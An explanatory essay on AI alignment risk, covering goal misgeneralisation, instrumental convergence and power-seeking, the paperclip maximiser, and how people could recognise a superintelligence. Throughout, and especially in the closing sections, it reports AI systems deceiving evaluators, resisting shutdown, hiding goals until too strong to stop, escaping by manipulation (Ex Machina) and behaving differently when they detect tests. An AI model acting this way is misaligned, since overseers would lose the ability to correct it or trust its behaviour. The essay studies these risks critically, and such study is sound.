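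Williamson's humanoids disregard human independence, just as the planning system disregards trees. Researchers call this mistake goal misspecification, which means that the goal developers or users give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. HAL had a different problem, because its makers gave it two conflicting orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers. Because the feedback rewarded approval, which was easier to measure than truth, the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

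One objection is that language models already have the common sense that the magic in the myth lacked. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell worries about a domestic robot that cooks the family cat because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Today's chatbots can explain why that would be wrong. A superintelligence would understand human wishes even better, so its makers could tell it to do what they mean instead of listing everything they care about.

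Russell similarly proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human values, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them by observing people's choices. He told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that what people ask for is only evidence of what they want. A robot built on this principle would have asked Midas whether he wanted his food, drink and relatives to turn to gold too.

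The usual reply is that knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand a widow's wishes better than her children do, and use that understanding to steal her savings. A machine that knows exactly what its makers meant will act on that knowledge only if one of its goals gives it a reason to. In the feedback experiment, the systems learned what convinces people, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

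The objection still matters because people don't need to write out a complete list of their values if they can build a machine that cares about what they want. The difficulty is then making the machine care, which developers currently try to do through training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even if the makers reward exactly the right thing, the machine may acquire a different goal. Training does not insert a goal directly. It strengthens whatever leads to rewarded behaviour, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The resulting failure is known as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a clear case of it with a simple video game called CoinRun:

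1. The agent, a program that controls the player's character, starts each level on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any.
2. In every training level, the coin is at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end therefore scores just as well as one that looks for the coin.
3. The agent becomes good at reaching the end of the level.
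4. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent can reach.
5. The agent still gets past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignores the coin and runs to the end.

An agent trained with a correct reward can still use its skills to pursue a goal the researchers did not intend. This can be worse than an ordinary breakdown. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points, doing worse than if it had stood still.

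Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a pattern in what a system does. Their definition does not require the system to desire the goal or represent it internally. Scores can also mislead about an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the coin experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

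Training often leaves the intended goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with the same experience would also have had to guess.

Language models make comparable mistakes. Shah and colleagues gave one called Gopher ten worked examples of simple algebra, each of which included questions to the user about the values of two unknowns. When they told it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" A more serious case in their collection is InstructGPT. Its developers meant it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave informative answers even when the information was harmful.

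Recent work treats the problem as real but partly fixable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods that might prevent such failures. To tell whether low-scoring agents had learned the wrong goal or just lacked skill, the researchers also scored them on a proxy goal they had never rewarded. The agents were competent enough to pursue the proxy goal in levels where it conflicted with the intended one.

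These experiments show that correct rewards do not guarantee the intended goal, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The game-playing agents lived in small simulated worlds, in tests that researchers had designed to separate two goals, and running to the right is hardly a long-term goal. More varied training also helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin agent did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Developers can vary training in the same way for any ambiguity that someone has thought of. This is much harder for the most important situation, in which the system has become more capable than the people supervising it, because developers cannot safely rehearse that situation.

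Some writers compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people came to care about food, love and status, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the review in Astral Codex Ten, they argue that nobody could have predicted monasteries or billion-dollar start-ups from the pressure to reproduce, and that the goals AI training produces may be just as remote from what developers reward. The analogy shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want another. It is weaker as a prediction, because evolution had no intentions and could not inspect its results, whereas developers can test a model, notice a fault and train it again.

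### Values learned from human writing

A language model also differs from evolution and the coin agent in that it begins by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. This is the best reason to think that its goals might be human-like. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easiest among those that fit the training. For an agent that sees only a screen full of obstacles, "go right" is easier to learn than "get the coin". A model that has read millions of accounts of people helping, cheating and forgiving one another may find "help this person" easier to learn than some strange substitute. Russell expected written and filmed records of human behaviour, including other people's reactions to it, to help machines learn what people value.

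Here too, a model can know about human values without caring about them. It can predict what a kind person would say without having kind goals, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Human writing also contains all sorts of values, and Capek's Radius came to favour conquest after reading the factory library. It contains many stories about rogue AI as well, and researchers have begun to test how these affect models. Developers then train their models with rewards, which can introduce faults like the coin agent's. InstructGPT had learned from human text and still gave people harmful information.

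None of this shows that the human-like values would fail to appear. A machine that learned from human writing is probably less likely to have a goal such as counting sand than one that learned only from a score. But a machine with human-like values would not necessarily have the goals its makers chose. People are ambitious, favour their own group and dislike taking orders. The Greek philosopher in Wiener's comparison, for example, had human values and did not want to be a slave.

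## Why different goals might make it dangerous

Having different goals doesn't make two parties enemies. A machine that counted the sand on a beach might never harm anyone. To show that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous, researchers have to add that it acts as an agent, choosing its actions for their long-term effects. They also claim that survival, resources and freedom from interference would help with most long-term goals, and that a superintelligence could secure these even if people objected.

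The argument requires a machine that both pursues goals in the world and is far more capable than people. A weather model that outperforms every meteorologist does no harm if it only produces forecasts, and a machine with ambitious goals but ordinary human abilities would probably be caught.

### Goals that help with other goals

In his pioneering paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that even an AI with a harmless goal will have certain "drives" unless its designers deliberately counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It would play less chess if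 someone gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has. Omohundro predicts that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very clever people still disputed the argument that a chess-playing machine would resist being switched off, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. The argument applies only to a machine that has a model of the world with itself in it, and that chooses its actions for their effect on all the chess it will ever play. Today's chess programs beat every human player, but none has ever resisted being closed, because they search only through positions on a board and don't represent the off switch.

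Omohundro gives a reason to expect machines to become consistent agents of this kind. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. A machine that can rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, until it weighed every outcome on a single scale. Bostrom, however, sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. If its beliefs break the rules of probability, a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs, and it saves effort.

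Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A student who doesn't know what career she wants can still be sure that good health and some savings will help. Bostrom lists five such goals for a machine: staying in existence, keeping its current final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

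He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to. A machine could likewise protect itself for practical reasons, as Skynet perhaps does.

Bostrom describes several exceptions to the thesis. Software can copy itself, so a program might not care whether any particular copy survives as long as some copy still pursues its goal. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to become cleverer. And if an agent is surrounded by equally powerful rivals, they may already have taken everything worth having.

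### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the argument is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that a well-meaning team makes a bad mistake in designing a superintelligence, and that its top goal turns out to be the manufacture of paperclips. The rest follows from the instrumental goals:

1. The machine wants as many paperclips as possible, so no number is ever enough.
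2. More metal, energy and factories would mean more paperclips, so it sets out to acquire them.
3. If its makers changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it resists.
4. People might switch it off, and they also occupy land and consist of usable matter. It therefore has two reasons to remove them, although it has nothing against them.
5. It converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

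The encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips make a good example because people are very unlikely to build such a machine and have no strong feelings about paperclips. If the machine were curing cancer or winning a war, readers might get distracted by whether the goal justified the harm. The example is a counterexample to the beliefs that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless and that only a machine that hates people would kill them. One imaginary case is enough to refute a claim about what must be true, but it can't show how likely such a machine is. Steps 2 to 5 follow only because Bostrom assumes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips.

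A goal that sounds modest, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, may have no natural stopping point. Bostrom considers a machine with the goal of making exactly 32. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If checking has no drawback under its goal and no other action would serve that goal better, it will check again, and it may acquire more resources to check more thoroughly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but still adds some. The machine would stop if its goal penalised checking, or if the goal were to be 99 per cent sure of having made 32 paperclips, so the example doesn't show that designers are unable to give such a goal a stopping point.

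### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such examples with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied an agent in a simplified world with a limited number of states. A reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and the optimal policy earns the highest total or average score. They asked what optimal policies have in common when the reward function could be almost anything.

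Suppose a robot is in a corridor. It can let someone switch it off, or it can walk on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the library or the garage. Each of these four final states receives a random score, drawn independently from the same continuous range, so ties practically never happen. The robot's only goal is to maximise its long-run average score, so its best policy is to go to the state with the highest score. Each state is equally likely to have that score, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four.

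If the robot can end up in any of *k* rooms by staying on, instead of three, the best policy avoids shutdown in *k*/(*k* + 1) of cases. That is 90 per cent with nine rooms and 99 per cent with 99 rooms. Staying on is usually best, even though nobody has given the robot a wish to survive, because it leads to more outcomes that might have the highest score.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require random scores. There are 24 ways to distribute any four different scores, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, among the four final states. The 9 falls on the off state in six of these and on a room in the other 18. The theorem extends this counting to more complicated worlds. If one choice leads to everything another does, apart from a change of labels, and to something more, it is at least as good for most goals. Here "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements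 of its scores favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy therefore keeps the player from dying right away, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's scoring.

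The result also depends on how much the robot values future scores. If it cared only about its score in the next moment, it would compare the off state with the next bit of corridor, and each would score higher half the time, however many rooms lay beyond. So the result supports the claim about long-term goals, but gives no reason to expect a short-sighted machine to resist shutdown.

### What the theorem assumes

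The theorem is about optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. A real machine sees only part of its surroundings and seldom finds the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They also show that the route to more power is not always the best one. In one small example, it was best for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

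Trained neural networks raise a further difficulty because their goals may differ from their reward functions, as the coin agent's did. A later version of the paper acknowledges in a footnote, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This assumption is roughly true for a chess program rewarded for winning, but false in other cases. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli accept that a trained agent may not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the mathematics to less capable decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their settings. Turner later regretted basing the original work on optimal policies.

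The philosopher David Thorstad raises a problem that would remain even if machines were optimal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he asks what happens if designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters can move around inside but never leave. If the robot in the corridor had a Dreamland of 100 states next to its three rooms, and all the states were scored at random, the best policy would enter Dreamland 100 times out of 103.

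If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remedy. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that a sensible machine would treat all 100 states as one, because which sheep it was counting wouldn't matter to its goals. In that case, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what a machine will do. A defender of the counting argument could answer that the rooms differ in ways that matter to most goals, while the dreams do not. That seems sensible to me, but it relies on a view about which goals machines are likely to have, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

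Thorstad also points out that an agent pursues the goal it has, not rearrangements of that goal. Most ways of putting a car's parts together produce something that won't move, but a buyer learns little from this about the cars on sale, because factories don't assemble them at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard depends on how training shapes goals, which the theorem doesn't address.

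### Capability without wanting

A system can have an ability without any tendency to use it. A model that answers questions about bank security could probably plan a robbery, but it has no use for the money. A superintelligence might likewise give excellent answers without having any long-term goals of its own.

It might be possible to build a system that only gives advice, but developers have commercial reasons to build agents as well. A customer who wants a holiday booked would rather pay for a system that books it, and tries another airline if the first website crashes, than for one that explains how to book. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes these incentives among the premises of his argument that AI might disempower humanity. Thorstad sets out and criticises that argument.

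Thorstad's main objection is that even if an agent has goals, the usefulness of an instrumental goal doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also hopes to receive his salary every month without planning to take over the world, so pursuing an instrumental goal to some degree doesn't imply pursuing it without limit.

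The argument for catastrophe depends on a machine that gives people very little weight, or gives something else so much that people hardly count in comparison. A small error in its goals would not be enough. For example, a machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone to get a little more tea.

Thorstad doubts that language models will go so badly wrong. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that an AI need not take a badly worded goal literally and cause a disaster, since the model took account of moral concerns the instruction left out. But it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do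 with real laboratories, because a machine whose only goal was the cure could give the same answer.

In Thorstad's bank robbery example, his other values restrain him, but the paperclip maximiser has no other values. The usefulness of power gives a machine little reason to harm people if it cares enough about them, but can make an odd goal dangerous if it doesn't.

### The drive to dominate

Some scientists think people who worry about this are confusing intelligence with ambition. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the human drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social primates, not from intelligence itself. Evolution rewarded ancestors who won contests for status and mates. A machine has no such ancestors, so its designers would have to add the ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the science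 writer Michael Shermer have made similar arguments.

This is a good objection to Ellison's AM and to Capek's Radius, who wants to be master over people. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose robot has no interest in status. Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, and even to kill anyone who might interfere. (Russell thinks a machine that was unsure what people wanted might let them switch it off.)

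The coffee robot does show another way that evolution matters. Human ambitions tend to be open-ended, so someone who has won one election often wants to win the next, whereas the robot's task ends when the cup reaches the table. Killing the neighbours to prevent interference would be slow and risky, since it would bring the police, and a good planner would walk to the café instead. A reason to avoid interference does not always justify a fight, and is likely to be weakest when the task is short and easy.

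### How much power intelligence brings

An agent that wants power may fail to get it. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that raw intelligence is overrated as a source of power. Everyday experience offers some support, since physicists don't usually govern countries and a brilliant prisoner may spend decades in his cell. Intelligence also helps little with some problems, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a careful child.

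The comparison with physicists is partly unfair, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as vastly better than people at social skills and general wisdom too. It would therefore be better at politics than any politician. He adds that software is easy to copy, so there could soon be many copies of it. He also expects it to invent new technologies quickly, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. For these reasons, he thinks the first superintelligence might well have no rival.

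A superintelligence would by definition outperform people, but its circumstances could still limit what it achieved. Bostrom's case relies heavily on mature molecular manufacturing, the ability to build objects with atomic precision, which nobody has yet developed. A superintelligence might still need months of experiments, as well as factories and metals, to develop this technology. It would be easier to stop during that time, unless people had already given it what it needed. Williamson's humanoids took over a town through free trials and paperwork, and a company that puts a machine in charge of its accounts and warehouses similarly gives it power it would otherwise have to gain for itself.

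In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the instrumental argument that power is useful for most final goals, but thinks it may predict less than people expect. Without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always tell which of its options brings more power. If one job offers a high salary and another offers influential friends, which one gives a person more power depends on what they want to do. The argument is more informative when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because someone who could have the salary, the friends and everything else would have more power on any ranking. It is therefore most informative about machines far more powerful than any that exist.

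### Trade instead of conflict

Even a very powerful machine might do better by trading with people than by fighting them. Economists have a standard argument, called comparative advantage, for why someone who is better at everything still gains from trade. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can write 100 programs or inspect ten bridges, while a human engineer can write one program or inspect one bridge. The machine offers to write five programs for the engineer if she inspects a bridge in return. Both gain, because the machine spends three minutes writing programs instead of six inspecting the bridge, and the engineer gets five programs for an hour's work instead of one.

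War would also be risky and might destroy things the machine could use. Thorstad reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options by leaving a machine with fewer agents to interact with. A machine may even be a more trustworthy trading partner than a person. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect its software to confirm this.

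But the bridge example compares trade only with not trading, and not with taking the other party's property. The engineer needs food, land and energy, and if the machine could use these to run a robot that inspects ten bridges an hour, it might gain more by taking them than by trading. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because the land that grew their feed had become more valuable for other things.

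People are in a stronger position than horses as long as they own what the machine needs and can defend it, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Even an indifferent machine then has a reason to cooperate, because it gains from trade. Bostrom warns that this reason lasts only while cooperation serves the machine's goal better than conflict would. If a machine that calculates digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from working with it, it would turn on people at once. Until then, it could behave exactly as a friendly machine would.

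## Could people recognise a superintelligence, or tell that its goals differ?

If a machine might behave well only while that suits it, people need to recognise both its capability (whether it is superintelligent) and its intent (whether its goals differ from human ones). Intent may take much longer to recognise, just as a bank may need years to find out whether a new cashier steals, though it can tell on her first morning whether she can add up.

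People might recognise that a machine was far more intelligent than they were without knowing what it wanted. They might also notice that its goals were odd but underestimate its ability to pursue them. The two tasks are still connected, because a more intelligent machine would be better at hiding its goals.

### A mind that nobody meant to build

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", a superintelligence emerges from the telephone system rather than from a laboratory trying to build one. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the story to the January 1964 issue of Playboy. The world's telephone exchanges become so thoroughly connected that the network turns into an AI. Every telephone rings at once, and a group of engineers try to work out why. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John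 Markoff, in which the network "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

The engineers have no test for a thinking network because nobody planned to build one. Their only evidence is a series of faults, which ordinary equipment also has. By the time they find the right explanation, the network already controls things that people depend on.

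Clarke's mechanism is implausible. Connecting a great many switches doesn't make them think, and the real telephone network has grown enormously since 1964 without showing any sign of a mind. Developers build modern AI systems deliberately and at great expense, but they don't choose every ability a system acquires in training, and they discover some only by testing afterwards. An ability that nobody thought to test for could go unnoticed for some time, even if everyone knew the system existed.

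### A mind that outgrows its examiners

In *Golem XIV* (1981, reissued in 2019), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, examiners know which machine to examine but still cannot tell what it is. The book opens with a foreword by a fictional scientist, Irving Creve, who explains how the Pentagon spent 276 billion dollars on computers to replace its generals. The early ones are easy to judge. Golem VI commands one side in a war game in 2020 and beats a staff of West Point's best graduates. Golem XIV, after almost two years of starting up, tells the experts that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it.

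The Pentagon lends the machine to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Creve and his colleagues become sure, mostly from indirect evidence, that it is far more intelligent than they are. Golem can model a visitor's mind well enough to predict what the visitor will think and say some way ahead. It also forecasts the achievements of unknown young scientists. Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) quotes it telling a 22-year-old doctoral student, "You will become a computer", apparently as a compliment. Most of its remarks are too difficult to publish, and some make sense to nobody alive. Golem has to simplify what it says for people to follow it, so they can tell that it is cleverer than they are but not by how much.

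The Pentagon's last hope is another computer, Honest Annie, which its builders expect to surpass every Golem. Annie accepts ordinary instruction for nine months, then stops responding to questions or anything else. Officials suspect the designers of sabotage and plan an FBI investigation. Some scientists later come to believe that Annie is as far above Golem as Golem is above people, though Creve says he has no settled opinion. A broken machine, a sabotaged machine and a machine with nothing to say to human beings would be equally silent. Both computers eventually disconnect themselves and all contact ends (Bereś, 2015, *The Massachusetts Monster*), so the examiners never find out which they had.

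An examiner needs the test-taker to cooperate. Solving a problem shows that a machine is able to, barring luck or cheating, but failing doesn't show that it is unable to, because it may be unwilling or the examiner may have set the test up badly.

Lem's case is less discouraging when an answer is easier to check than to find. A weak chess player can tell that she has lost, and anyone with a calculator can check whether a machine has factored a number correctly by multiplying the factors. It is harder to judge a machine's advice on economic policy, because the effects take years to appear and good advice may look foolish in the meantime. A superintelligence must also excel in practically every field, so no single test could identify one. Some computer scientists argue from computability theory that no general procedure could either.

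### Two scores for one model

Researchers already have trouble agreeing on what a high test score means. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based computer games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people normally need.

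In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they came from two different harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to the games:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
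| Purpose | Comparing all companies' models on equal terms | Seeing what a model does with its own company's memory features |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Working in the standard harness is a little like playing a long game over several evenings with only a notebook to remind you of what you had worked out. The other harness lets the model keep much more of its earlier thinking, which affected its score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard one.

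OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates" the benchmark, citing only the higher figure, 99.9 per cent. News reports then compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which admits it made the same comparison, explains that it was unfair because the earlier model's score came from the standard harness.

OpenAI also objected to that low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and compress its history, the model solved all six levels. The official score accurately recorded what the model had done under the standard conditions, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do. The standard score is probably the better one for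 choosing between two companies' models, but the higher score matters more for recognising a dangerous capability, because people who deploy a system will normally give it the best tools they have.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" but declined to call the model an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world often lacks. It had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, but with the adapter, Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

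A superintelligence would have to be much more capable than an AGI, and ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a system is that capable. Ordinary people can solve all the games in the test, so a moderately clever machine and an immensely clever one could both get nearly everything right.

### The top of the scale

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, uses a scale with no perfect score. It compares the systems with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

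1. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take.
2. It gives each AI system six attempts at every task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a human expert needs.
4. The task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance is the system's time horizon.

GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long it works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

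METR can estimate the halfway point reliably only if it has enough tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore tell that a system exceeds the range it can measure reliably, but not by how much.

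METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled professionals to spend weeks on each one. Longer tasks would still not be enough for a superintelligence, which could do things no person can do in any amount of time, so METR would have no human time to compare against.

The figures are less exact than they look, even well below the ceiling. METR (March 2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about the human times might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. METR (January 2026) also noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A 16-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't make a system superintelligent, although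 it might make the system dangerous in a field such as computer security.

### The examiner as the target

Of the machines discussed so far, only Annie may have misled its examiners. Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is about a machine that misleads its examiner. Nathan, the owner of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall for several days. During power cuts that seem to stop Nathan's cameras, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan and appears to be falling in love with him. Caleb decides to free her.

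Nathan then explains that Caleb misunderstood the test. Ava was a prisoner, and Nathan wanted to see whether she could use Caleb to escape. She had to imagine what Caleb wanted and persuade him that she could give it to him. Nathan had made this easier by basing her face on Caleb's taste in pornography. He considers the experiment a success and thinks he has stopped the escape, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. Ava kills Nathan with the help of another robot, leaves Caleb trapped in the house and escapes by helicopter.

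Caleb recognises Ava's intelligence but misreads her intent. Nathan reads her intent correctly but underestimates what she can achieve, and neither man's partial understanding saves him. Caleb also relies on very unreliable evidence, because everything he knows about Ava's feelings comes from Ava, who needs his help.

A machine can mislead an examiner without Ava's cunning. Feedback that rewarded approval was enough to make the AI systems more convincing but no more accurate.

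### The treacherous turn

The obvious way to check a machine's goals is to watch how it behaves while it is still weak enough to control. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument that this may not work. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots, during which the cleverer machines make fewer mistakes. People conclude that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." A laboratory then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The argument continues as follows:

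1. The system has a final goal that its makers did not intend.
2. While it is weak, they can shut it down or change its goal if they notice.
3. If it understands this, it has a reason to behave as they wish. As it becomes cleverer, it also gets better at working out what they wish.
4. The makers take its improving behaviour as evidence that its goals are good, and release it.
5. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer needs their approval and pursues its own goal.

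Like the machine that calculates digits of pi, the system may cooperate until it can get more by force, without having planned this from the beginning. Its goals stay the same throughout. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, treats the ability to get more by force and the ability to resist being switched off as separate thresholds of capability.

Bostrom also describes a system that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to give the next version much the same goal. It might break down in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it believe they have learned something and trust its successor more.

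Good behaviour is weak evidence that a system has the intended goals, because a system with other goals may hide them. Suppose that a developer could build any of 100 systems. Eighty have the intended goals, ten have other goals and show it, and ten have other goals and hide it. A test removes the ten that show it. Ten of the remaining 90 still have the wrong goals, so the share has fallen from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Repeating the same test a thousand times would not lower it further, because the same ten would pass each time. If all 20 systems with other goals were clever enough to hide them, every system would pass and the developer would learn nothing from the result.

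The philosopher John Danaher predicted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that critics would seize on the reasoning in this part of Bostrom's book. One complaint is that no behaviour could count against the argument, because it treats bad behaviour as a sign of danger and explains away good behaviour. That goes too far, since passing the test did lower the danger in the example. But the remaining danger depends entirely on how many systems hide their goals, and the example's figure of ten is invented. Bostrom explains why a system might hide its goals but doesn't estimate how many would.

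Lem described the same mistake decades earlier. His engineers build loyalty to the president into their computers as deeply as evolution built instincts into people. One machine, Ethor Bis, resists every attempt to corrupt it, so nobody protests much when a Golem takes a senior post at the White House the following year. Professor Patch has warned that a sufficiently advanced computer could question any principle its makers gave it and find a way round those it couldn't openly reject, but officials ignore him and try to discredit him. Golem XIV, rather than act treacherously, announces that it won't serve the Pentagon. This is helpful because it reveals the machine's unwanted goals while the Pentagon can still take it apart.

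### Models that notice they are being tested

A system can time its misbehaviour only if it can tell when misbehaving is safe, for instance by recognising whether it is being tested. This ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure some of this awareness by searching the reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which examines AI systems for signs of deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

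Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes an attempt to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about principles that forbid such actions, then tested it in 26 kinds of situation that it had not met in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that a model was less likely to act covertly if it believed it was being tested, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

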